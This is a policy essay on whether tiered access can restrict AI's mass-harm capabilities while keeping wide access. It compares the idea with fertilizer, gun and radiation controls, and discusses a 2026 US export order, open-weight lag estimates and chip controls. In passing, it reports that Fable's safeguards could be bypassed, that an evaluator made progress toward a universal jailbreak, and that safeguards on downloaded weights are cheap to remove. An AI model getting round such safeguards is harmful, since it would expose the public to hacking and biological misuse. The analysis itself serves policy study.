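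OpenAI conceded that the limits would also prevent some defensive work. The limits apply to customers, so they don't address risks inside the company, such as those from a model still in the laboratory. In an earlier security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards during testing. It believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident.

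### The American order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign person, anywhere in the world, use Fable or Mythos. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The fullest account is *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown.

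The firm cites press reports that an American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and reach the unrestricted hacking abilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. It would have struggled to comply even if it had known its direct customers' nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that businesses build models into sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents. A foreign employee might use Fable through one of these without opening an Anthropic account.

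On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos became available again first, although it has fewer safeguards. This order fits the government's concern, which was that strangers could turn Fable into something like Mythos. Approved operators of critical infrastructure already had permission to use the dangerous functions.

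The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* mentions reports that extra guardrails had eased the government's concerns.

The order's legal basis was shaky. One of the two provisions that Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

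The order worked remarkably well as an emergency stop, and no such stop is possible for fertilizer, because nobody can make every bag in the world unusable in an evening. But it was barely a licensing system. Under the American explosives act of 1917, a buyer knew which office issued licences, what a licence cost and where to appeal. In June 2026 Commerce had published no technical threshold for the models it meant to control, and officials and companies were still working out a repeatable process for releases. Access first returned through an exemption for selected partners.

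Nationality was also a poor match for the danger, because a trick that gets past Fable's safeguards works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Export law gave the department a tool for dealing with foreigners, so the department used it. An order to repair the safeguards by a set date and pass an agreed test would have addressed the problem more directly, but somebody would have had to prepare the test beforehand.

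Nationality still affected access in September, when Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations while it discussed wider access with the government. This limit is easier to administer because staff can check where a few approved organisations are based.

### The parts these schemes share with physical regimes

| Working part | Physical example | Nearest equivalent for AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
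| Threshold | Activity of a radioactive source | OpenAI's "Critical" rating; computing-power limits in law |
| Check on the person | Gun licence | Verification programmes for cybersecurity and biology |
| Records or reports | Reports of suspicious precursor sales | 30 days of stored requests |
| Reformulation | Diluted fertilizer | Fable's classifiers and weaker substitute answers |
| Ban | Strong ammonium nitrate for private buyers | The shutdown of June 2026 |
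| Limit on instructions | Unpublished bioweapon protocols | Rerouted questions on virology or software exploits |

Some of these equivalents are loose. Classifiers work outside the model and leave it unchanged, whereas removing dangerous material from the training data changes the product itself. European shops report suspicious buyers to a public authority, but Anthropic describes its stored requests as a way to catch attacks and reduce false alarms, not as a way to alert the police.

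The bigger difference is that fertilizer controls are divided among a legislature, which sets the threshold, an authority, which issues the licence, and a shop, which checks it. Anthropic and OpenAI each rate their own products, choose the safeguards, vet the customers and keep the records, with some government involvement in deciding who gets the restricted version.

### Computing power as a measure of quantity

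Lawmakers who wanted a threshold outside the companies' control chose the amount of computation used for training, measured in floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶.

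A developer can estimate the total before training begins. A common formula is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens of training text

so a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European line. This is convenient for regulators, who don't have to wait for a model to exist and then argue about how to test it.

But the link between computing power and ability keeps changing, because developers find better methods and need less computing each year to produce a given ability. If the amount needed fell to a third every year, then after two years a model trained with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations could do what once took 10²⁵, and it would be far below the legal threshold. The same threshold would then mark quite different abilities.

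Distillation widens the gap between training compute and capability, because a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and skip much of the original effort. A model can also improve after the main training, through better tools or more computing time for each answer. Total training compute also doesn't measure what a model is good at. Fable and Mythos have the same total, but Anthropic lets anyone use one and vets the users of the other.

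Radiation regulators solved a similar problem by dividing each source's activity by a danger value. Computing power is comparable to activity, but there is no agreed danger value to divide it by. The right value would also change every year, unlike the value for americium, which is as harmful as it was in 2006.

The EU can adjust its threshold of 10²⁵ operations and can designate a model that falls below it, which helps if officials act quickly. Toh and Jain suggest using computing power to set a minimum tier, which other evidence can raise. They would give most weight to tests of dangerous abilities when deciding which systems belong in the top tier. They also observe that these laws set requirements for developers as models get stronger, but few rules on who may use the models. The developer of a model above the EU threshold has extra duties, but the public can still use the model.

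### An advantage for defenders

In June 2025, cybersecurity researchers proposed a strategy called differential access. It is meant to keep AI tools from attackers, as restrictions usually are, but also to get those tools to defenders sooner, on the grounds that attackers will eventually find an open-weight model, steal a better one or build their own. If defenders have been refused the same abilities in the meantime, the restriction has made things worse.

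The researchers describe three approaches. Developers would promote weaker tools to everyone, manage access to stronger ones through identity checks and detailed permissions, and by default deny the most dangerous ones to all but a few. The choice depends on the model, the defender's importance, and the defender's ability to use the tool without losing control of it.

Those two qualities often don't go together. A small water company may be vital to a town and have nobody on its staff who could operate an advanced hacking model safely. One proposed scheme avoids this problem by keeping the model with a trusted operator, such as a government, which attacks other organisations' systems with their consent and tells them what it found. Anthropic sells a similar product, Claude Security. It uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews, but it doesn't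 give the customer unrestricted use of the model.

Glasswing began close to denial by default, and the later verification programmes look more like managed access. Whether this helped defenders overall depends on how many flaws they fixed before attackers had similar tools, which a count of approved organisations doesn't measure.

### Letting the highest rating decide

Toh and Jain's design would put whole systems into tiers. The learning tier allows anonymous use and downloadable weights. The research tier adds registration, identity checks and monitoring as capability rises. In the third tier, only vetted organisations can use frontier systems, which are hosted or available under a similar controlled arrangement. The design also sets a ceiling above all three tiers, beyond which nobody should build or run a system.

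A system's tier is the highest of its four ratings:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

where the ratings, each from 1 to 3, are for capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record, in that order. A developer that has not yet shown its safeguards to be sound may find its system placed one tier higher until it does.

The rule errs towards restriction. Suppose a harmless system belongs in the lowest tier on all four measures, and each rating has an independent 10% chance of being too high. The chance that at least one rating is too high, which would move the whole system into a higher tier, is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

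Autonomy is a particular difficulty. Toh and Jain's five-step scale puts systems that work for long periods with delegated authority at the second-highest step, and those that can create further agents at the highest. Either step pushes a system towards the frontier tier. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to individual subscribers as a model that can work for days and direct hundreds of other agents. A strict regulator would have to withdraw the model from these subscribers, however good its safeguards on hacking and biology were.

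The same rule can be too lenient when moderate risks combine. Toh and Jain argue that autonomy multiplies the harm from any misuse, but a system with a middle rating on every measure stays in the middle tier. Regulators add up radioactive sources because several moderate ones can together be seriously dangerous.

Restricting topics within a model, as the companies do, limits ordinary users less than reserving the whole model for vetted people, but it relies entirely on the classifiers. If someone defeats them, as the government feared in June, an unvetted member of the public can use a top-tier model. Vetted-only access avoids this failure.

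### Who would assign the tiers

Toh and Jain consider whether developers, regulators or independent evaluators should assign a system's tier. Developers can act fastest and know their models best, but nobody verifies their ratings, and they earn money from release. A regulator's decision has legal force, though it is likely to be slow and crude. Toh and Jain prefer independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, which would certify a system's tier based on published tests and the developer's evidence. An international standards body would write the criteria.

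In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI rate their own models, outside testers attack the safeguards, and American officials have a say in who gets the restricted versions. The new American policy on synthetic DNA divides the work more clearly, with a government institute testing the suppliers who screen orders. A similar arrangement for AI seems the most promising of the three options, provided that the evaluators have enough staff to keep up with new releases. Anthropic, for example, released three versions of Fable between June and November.

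Evaluators would also need the power to delay a release. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in only a brief initial test. Anthropic published that result in the launch announcement, on the day the model went on sale.

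## Why copyable model weights break the comparison

Anthropic could keep repairing Fable 5's safeguards after the launch because the weights had never left its computers. If it had published them, anyone who downloaded the June version could have kept using it, whatever the company fixed later. Controls on physical goods also depend on where a thing is, how much of it exists and who has it, and most of those facts are different for a file.

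### A tonne of fertilizer and a file of weights

| Property | Tonne of fertilizer | File of weights | What stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does use consume it? | Yes | No | Purchase limits and sale reports |
| What does another one cost? | About as much as the first | Almost nothing | Licensing a few suppliers |
| Does quantity matter? | Yes | No | Thresholds by amount |
| Can inspectors find or trace it? | Often | Rarely | Inventories and tracking |
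| Can a government recall it? | Partly | No | Buybacks and late bans |
| Can the holder alter it? | Yes, batch by batch | Yes, once for everybody | Reformulation and approval before sale |

An explosion uses up the fertilizer, so a bomber who wants to try again has to buy more, and a seller gets another chance to notice. Running a model doesn't use up the weights, so someone who has them can make a thousand attempts without going back to a supplier, and there is no later sale to record or report.

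Model weights are easy to copy because even a very large model is just a file. A trillion weights at four bits each take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes a little over an hour to download at one gigabit per second. Unlike a shop that sells a tonne of fertilizer, a person who gives away weights still has them, so every recipient can become a supplier.

Regulators can add up radioactive sources because more material is more dangerous. Two copies of a model on one drive are no more dangerous than one, so a threshold has to depend on what the model can do. Quantity matters only when someone runs the model, because ten times as many processors can run roughly ten times as many copies at once.

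A stolen caesium source sets off radiation detectors and leaves an empty container at the hospital. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory check does not reveal the theft. Models also get harder to trace each time they change hands. Public repositories hold millions of models, many of them altered versions of a fairly small number of originals. Toh and Jain point out that responsibility becomes less clear each time someone modifies a model and re-uploads it.

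Governments can recall some physical goods. Australians who handed in guns during the buyback no longer had them, but a buyback of model weights would pay people for one copy while they kept another.

People can alter both diluted fertilizer and a downloaded model, but a bomb-maker has to rework the fertilizer for every bomb. Anyone who has downloaded a model can usually remove its safeguards cheaply, then share the altered version. This also weakens approval before sale, because nobody has to test altered versions. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it to their own work.

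Fertilizer is an easy case for regulators. Bacteria and files for printing guns are closer to model weights, because bacteria multiply and the files spread as easily as any others. But bacteria need a laboratory and skilled care, and someone with a gun file still has to print each gun, whereas a hacking model needs only a computer.

### One release is enough

Suppose 20 people want restricted fertilizer for a bomb, and each has a 5% chance of getting past the controls. On average, one of them succeeds. The other 19 get no fertilizer unless that person gives up some of theirs.

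Now suppose 20 developers can build a model with a mass-harm capability, and each has a 5% chance of releasing the weights. A developer might do so on purpose, by misjudging the danger, or through a leak like the one that spread Meta's LLaMA. If p is the chance for each developer and n is the number of developers, then

chance of at least one release = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

After a release, all 20 would-be attackers can download the model. On average, about 13 of them (0.64 × 20) get it, compared with one for the fertilizer. The controls have the same 5% failure rate in both cases.

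To bring the joint risk down to 5%, each developer would have to cut its failure rate to about 0.26%, or one in 390. If each developer instead has a 5% risk per year, the chance of at least one release within three years is about 95%.

These figures are only illustrative, and the formula assumes that the developers' chances are independent, but one government can change many of them at once. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If 12 of the 20 developers were Chinese and Beijing reliably stopped them from releasing dangerous models, the joint risk would drop from 64% to 34%.

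China has not decided whether to do anything like that, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). In a July speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI but also called for "security and controllability". Webster thinks that Chinese policy has long insisted on both development and security, and that some observers ignored the call for security when they took the speech as a commitment to open releases whatever the risk.

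A ban on publishing dangerous model weights has to stop every capable developer, including those in other countries, because anyone can copy the weights after a single release. Gun laws can save lives even though some criminals get guns, because each criminal has to find one. This difference weakens a comparison in Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, which likens the case against a ban to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Opponents of a ban argue that it would stop only law-abiding Americans, because published weights are "shared globally in minutes", in the words of the AI reporter Tony Peng. A ban could still delay the first release, and its value would then depend on how long the delay lasts.

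### How far open-weight models are behind

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best hosted model and in an open-weight one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the most detailed estimate for hacking, which is four to seven months.

In one of its two kinds of test, AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones that suit a technically minded beginner to ones that usually take more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as the best hosted models from February, which gives the lower figure of four months.

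The upper figure comes from simulated computer networks that a model has to break into by itself. One imitates a company with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as a hosted model released a little under seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because there were only a few networks.

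The simulated networks had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company. This matters less for the lag, since the hosted models had the same advantage. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its setup to get their best performance.

Later estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that open-weight and proprietary models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match earlier scores by the best proprietary ones.

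| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, open-weight models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, for the newer GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

The hacking estimates overlap, so they don't clearly show that the lag is still shrinking. Mozilla's figures are stronger evidence that it is. They show that the length of task open-weight models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about 11 months, but AI trends are rarely steady enough to make such a projection reliable.

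All these estimates come from matching an open-weight model with an older hosted one, so they can't show how long today's best hosted model will stay ahead. AISI warned about this limitation in July, because Claude Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump in hacking ability that April and no open-weight model had matched it.

American and British government testers tried Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. It was far behind the leading American models at exploiting them, though it was the best open-weight model so far, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, which followed in October, roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks.

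The lag on that test was a little over four months if counted from the release of Mythos 5 in June, or about six months if counted from Mythos Preview in April, assuming Preview was already as good on these networks. Restricting access to Mythos gave defenders that much time before people without any vetting could get a model that performed similarly on the test.

Defenders can fix many flaws in half a year, but that is short compared with the roughly 19 years the IRA needed to find an easy way around diluted fertilizer.

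### The falling cost of using a capability

A dangerous capability may at first cost so much to use that only governments and rich criminal groups can afford it, but this protection also weakens as the cost falls. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100,000 today would cost about $7,700 in a year and $590 in two. Someone with $1,000 could afford it in just under 22 months.

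Costs fall fastest at the start, at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the early rate lasted a full year, the $100,000 task would cost about $1,300 by the end of it. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

The 13-fold figure comes from tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, where a program can check the answer. A real attack also has the costs of failed attempts and human planning, which may fall more slowly. Some of the decline could come from companies selling at a loss.

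AISI's figures are closer to the dangerous case because they cover hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for a hosted model released four months earlier. That 2.5-fold drop is close to what we would expect over four months at the 13-fold yearly rate. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for a hosted model released five months earlier, a 45-fold drop. AISI used advertised prices, so someone who runs the models on other machines may pay more or less.

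Cheaper models also help defenders, who can check more software for the same money. But high prices shut out small-time criminals only for a while.

### What stays physical

Training a leading model still takes so much hardware that few organisations can afford it and none can easily hide it. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. The largest AI data centres now use nearly a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes.

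Chips are a chokepoint for this reason. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and has worked with allies, especially the Netherlands and Japan, to restrict the machines that make them. In the release formula, this kind of control reduces n, the number of developers who could build a dangerous model. With five developers instead of 20, each still with a 5% chance of release, the chance of at least one release falls from 64% to 23%.

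Some chips get past the controls, as usually happens with controls on physical goods. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers took $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. But smugglers have to move every chip, so stopping a shipment still keeps some chips out of China. Chinese-made chips may be a bigger problem for the policy. A Chinese developer reportedly used them to train a strong model released in June 2026, according to AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*.

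Better methods weaken the controls further, because they let a developer do more with the same hardware. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which built a competitive model by using memory more efficiently and training on artificially generated data. The number of developers who can build the best model may therefore stay small while the number who can match last year's best grows quickly.

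Lawfare calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template", because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of restrictions. It suggests that the controls may have sped this up. The narrowing alone doesn't prove that the controls failed, since the gap might have narrowed faster without them. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. A delay helps a tiered regime if defenders use the time, but it doesn't keep the dangerous tier closed.

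### Controls on the computers that run a model

Khawam's idea of applying export controls at chokepoints after publication looks most promising for large models. Running a model with a trillion weights at a reasonable speed takes processors with at least 500 gigabytes of combined memory. That is far more than a home computer has, so most people who download such a model would have to rent the processors.

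A hosting company can check its customers, refuse to offer a particular model and close accounts. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity, so American rules would reach a large share of the market. But hosts abroad could rent out machines, and a host doesn't always know what its customers are running. The restriction would work best against people who want a ready-made service.

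Repositories are another place to intervene. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on open-weight models, notes that a repository controls which security checks it runs on files and which access restrictions it enforces. Removing a dangerous model from the main repositories would make it harder to find, much as takedowns did for gun files, but it wouldn't affect existing copies.

The strongest reply to Khawam is that users don't need a host to run a small model. A model with 30 billion weights at four bits each takes up 15 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good gaming computer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. If large open-weight models trail the leading models by four to seven months, controls on hosting would add perhaps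 five to eight months before a home computer could do the same work.

Even that estimate may be too low for long attacks. Epoch AI's finding is from 2025 and isn't specific to hacking. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, and small models may have the same weakness. One home computer also can't attack thousands of targets at once, so anyone planning a large campaign would still need to rent, buy or steal a lot of computing power. Khawam's approach therefore seems a worthwhile way to delay and limit misuse, but it can't replace a decision about whether to publish the weights.

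### Which controls survive copying

Before model weights are published, a regulator can use nearly all the tools it uses for physical goods. It can set a threshold based on tests, require vetting of staff, and inspect the few data centres that store the weights. A US export rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, took roughly this approach. It barred exports of the most powerful unpublished weights to countries such as China and Russia, and set security standards for data centres that stored them in much of the rest of the world. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the rule exempted open-weight models.

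Once a model's weights are published, nobody can vet the people who download copies from strangers, and no provider has records of what they do with the model. A ban can make possession illegal but can't get the copies back. A threshold still helps a government decide which models to worry about, but the government can do little about a model that has already been published.

Reformulation still partly works when model weights can be copied. If the developer left dangerous material out of the training data, every copy has the same gap until someone retrains the model and shares the result.

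Copying a model's weights weakens controls on physical steps the least. DNA companies can still screen orders, and a hosting company can turn away someone who needs a hundred processors. A person running a small hacking model on a home computer needs neither, so the remaining protections are what the developer left out of the model and what the targets have done to secure their systems.

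## Can wide access and restriction coexist in AI? The arguments

The hopeful view of tiers for AI rests on three premises:

1. Societies already let the public have ordinary versions of dangerous things while restricting the most dangerous ones.
2. These arrangements keep harm tolerable at an acceptable cost.
3. AI resembles those things in the respects that matter.

If all three premises hold, wide access to AI can coexist with restrictions on its mass-harm capabilities. If "can" means only that this is possible, the conclusion needs little more than the first premise. It needs all three if "can" means that tiers would actually keep such capabilities from people who would use them.

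### Regimes that luck made possible

The first premise is plainly true of fertilizer, guns and radioactive sources. But a list of tiered systems that work leaves out anything governments could not divide into tiers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines such a technology.

Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. A government might close its physics departments, but other scientists would work out the secret. It might ban glass after a few cities were destroyed, but pieces of glass would still be lying everywhere. It could not restrict dangerous materials while leaving ordinary ones open, because they would be the same materials. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium,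 which are very hard to make. Bostrom attributes this to luck, not wise policy.

The historical regimes therefore show that tiers are possible when the dangerous version depends on something scarce. They don't show how often a new technology will have such a version, so the list can't be used as a success rate. The weak reading is unaffected, since AI companies already run tiers for hosted models.

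### Are attacks rare because few people want to commit them?

The second premise is harder to defend. Except for pesticide bans, where researchers could count deaths, the regimes have mostly targeted harms that were already rare. GAO repeatedly used fake companies to obtain radioactive material, yet no one is known to have detonated a dirty bomb. The regimes may be getting credit for preventing harms that few people would try to cause anyway.

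In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander offers a similar reason for calm about biology, noting that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists as bioterrorism is zero. This shows that most bioterrorists are incompetent, but it is a poor measure of the total danger, since a list of twenty failures and one attack that killed a million people would also have a median of zero.

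In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. He has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking, and he worries that policy built around extreme scenarios will be bad. American bombings fit his doubt, since none after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing has killed close to the 168 people who died there.

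The usual answer is that a flat record can't rule out a jump caused by something new. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience "the Lucretius problem". On its own this is a bit too easy, because it would excuse any alarming forecast. Bostrom gives a more specific reason to expect change. Among any large population there will be a few people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves, a group Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual". What matters is how many of them are able to act:

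expected attackers = people who are able × share who are willing

Suppose 10,000 people have the skills for a mass-casualty attack and one person in a million wants to commit one. The expected number of attackers is 0.01, so there will probably be none. If an AI model gives the same skills to 100 million people, the expected number is 100, although nobody's motives have changed.

These numbers are invented, and the formula treats ability and willingness as independent, which they probably aren't. People who spend ten years learning virology usually have careers and colleagues to lose, so the past looks safer than the formula suggests. But a tool that let people gain the skill without those ten years would remove a safeguard that no law created. An attacker would still need materials and persistence, and many give up.

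The destructiveness of a single attack also matters. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a year to make a weapon. If the weapon is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if it is a germ, a single group could kill billions with one release. Bostrom leaves open whether we will ever discover such a technology, though Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo have sought nuclear and biological weapons.

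The rarity of willing attackers supports the claim that harm has been tolerable but weakens the claim that tiers kept it tolerable. If harm stayed tolerable because few people were able to attack, the second premise could be true of the past and still give no reassurance about AI.

Restricting access to fertilizer imposes an acceptable burden, but this is much less true of the most dangerous goods. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sceptical of extraordinary government action on AI, lists what nuclear nonproliferation has required: an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

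### A restriction that wears out

The main objection to the third premise is that model weights have no such dependence once someone has published them. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, adds an objection that would apply even if nobody ever published or leaked any weights. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of things a restriction can target.

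A frontier target is whatever the best models can do at the time. Regulators can follow it by watching the few organisations with enormous computing clusters. A fixed-capability target is one particular ability, such as helping a novice to make smallpox. The first model with that ability may be very expensive, but the cost of matching it falls quickly, so regulators must watch a growing number of people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion because of the traces of uranium in the soil.

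The capabilities needed to cause mass harm stay the same over time. A virus that could start a pandemic in 2026 will be just as deadly in 2030, when much cheaper models may be able to help someone make it. Toner concludes that a permanent restriction would become more invasive and less effective. But Toner also thinks many supporters of open models stop the argument there, as if showing that a restriction will fail made the danger go away.

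Toner's alternative is to use the "adaptation buffer", the period after people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability but before it is widely available. Governments could use this time to screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines that work against many pathogens, and help power and water companies improve their security. They could lengthen the buffer by forecasting abilities earlier or modestly delaying their spread, and Toner supports limited restrictions for that purpose.

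The third premise therefore has to claim only that AI will resemble fertilizer for long enough to get defences in place. Whether it does depends on how quickly institutions work, and the early evidence is discouraging. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, and suggested stronger DNA screening. The new American screening policy takes full effect only in October 2027, more than two years later. In hacking ability, open-weight models have trailed hosted ones by a matter of months. Toner admits that if progress is very fast and several threats arrive together, "I don't particularly like our chances".

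### Do open weights help defenders more than attackers?

A delay would matter less if everyone could defend themselves with the same models that attackers use. American companies that back open weights made this case in July 2026 in a joint statement, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The statement began with a few dozen signatories. By early August it had 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Although Google and OpenAI mostly offer closed models, both joined within days, while Anthropic stayed out, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

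The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that altered copies are hard to track, but they argue that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights". They say defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. They add that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a handful of them creates "single points of failure". The companies want any protections to follow "real and demonstrated harms".

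Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a separate statement. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He also rejected a ban on American firms using Chinese models, because the criminals who might misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, a newsletter from August 2026, makes the same point about vaccines and holds that attackers generally have the advantage.

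Each side may be right about its own example. In software, the model that finds a flaw can also help to repair it, and the owner can send the repair to every user in a day. People can't be protected from a pathogen that way. The companies' statement discusses cybersecurity but not biology, so its argument doesn't address the biological risks that worry Amodei most. Even in software, the advantage depends on somebody making the repair, which a small water company may not do for months.

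Anthropic proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. This would have to be global and include China to work. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because they threaten China too. Beijing may also be moving towards restriction for its own reasons. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from October 2026, discusses draft Chinese export controls that may signal a retreat from open releases.

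Amodei does not specify what should happen to a model that fails. A company that hosts a failing model can add classifiers and vet the users. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on either, so it couldn't publish a failing model unless it could build the protection into the weights. Amodei mentions research on "modular training strategies" that might help. Applying the same tests to hosted and open-weight models could then keep open weights out of the top tier entirely. The critic Mike Masnick seems to suspect this, judging by the title of Masnick (2026), *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, which continues "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". A rule that stops only the models that fail a published test is still much narrower than a ban on the whole category, but its supporters should admit that it does ban those models.

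The Next Web finds an inconsistency in Anthropic's position. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, the company objected that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the same capability. Supporters of open weights similarly argue that a restriction takes a capability away only from people who follow the rules. Anthropic can reply that this is why it wants one test for everybody, but that works only if the test applies to everybody, and at present it does not.

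Both camps also have money at stake. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. Chip makers and hosting companies sell more when anyone can run a model, and Anthropic earns its money from models that only it controls. These interests are a reason to check both camps' claims, but they don't show which claims are false.

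### Opening a model by degrees

Özcan and colleagues argue that developers need not choose between publishing a model and withholding it. Under their proposal, developers would publish most models, and a model's openness would depend on how well its safety had been demonstrated. For models above a set danger threshold, approved researchers could download the weights, while others could experiment in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that gives them access to the model but not its weights.

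The proposal's main advantage is a common standard, because one company's caution achieves little if another releases an equivalent model. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its model Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for weapons and kept the weights private, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, which scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may not have been as dangerous, but no shared test existed to check.

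Verified downloads are the weakest part of tiered access. Meta vetted researchers for its first LLaMA model, but the weights leaked in about a week. Özcan and colleagues cite medical databases as a precedent, but a leaked database harms the people whose records it contains, while anyone can use a leaked model to harm others. Sandboxes keep most of the research value with much less risk, so they look like the better choice for models capable of mass harm. Özcan and colleagues also concede that capabilities may eventually become too dangerous for any tier of openness, "leaving most of the world without access to them".

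### Waiting for the first small disaster

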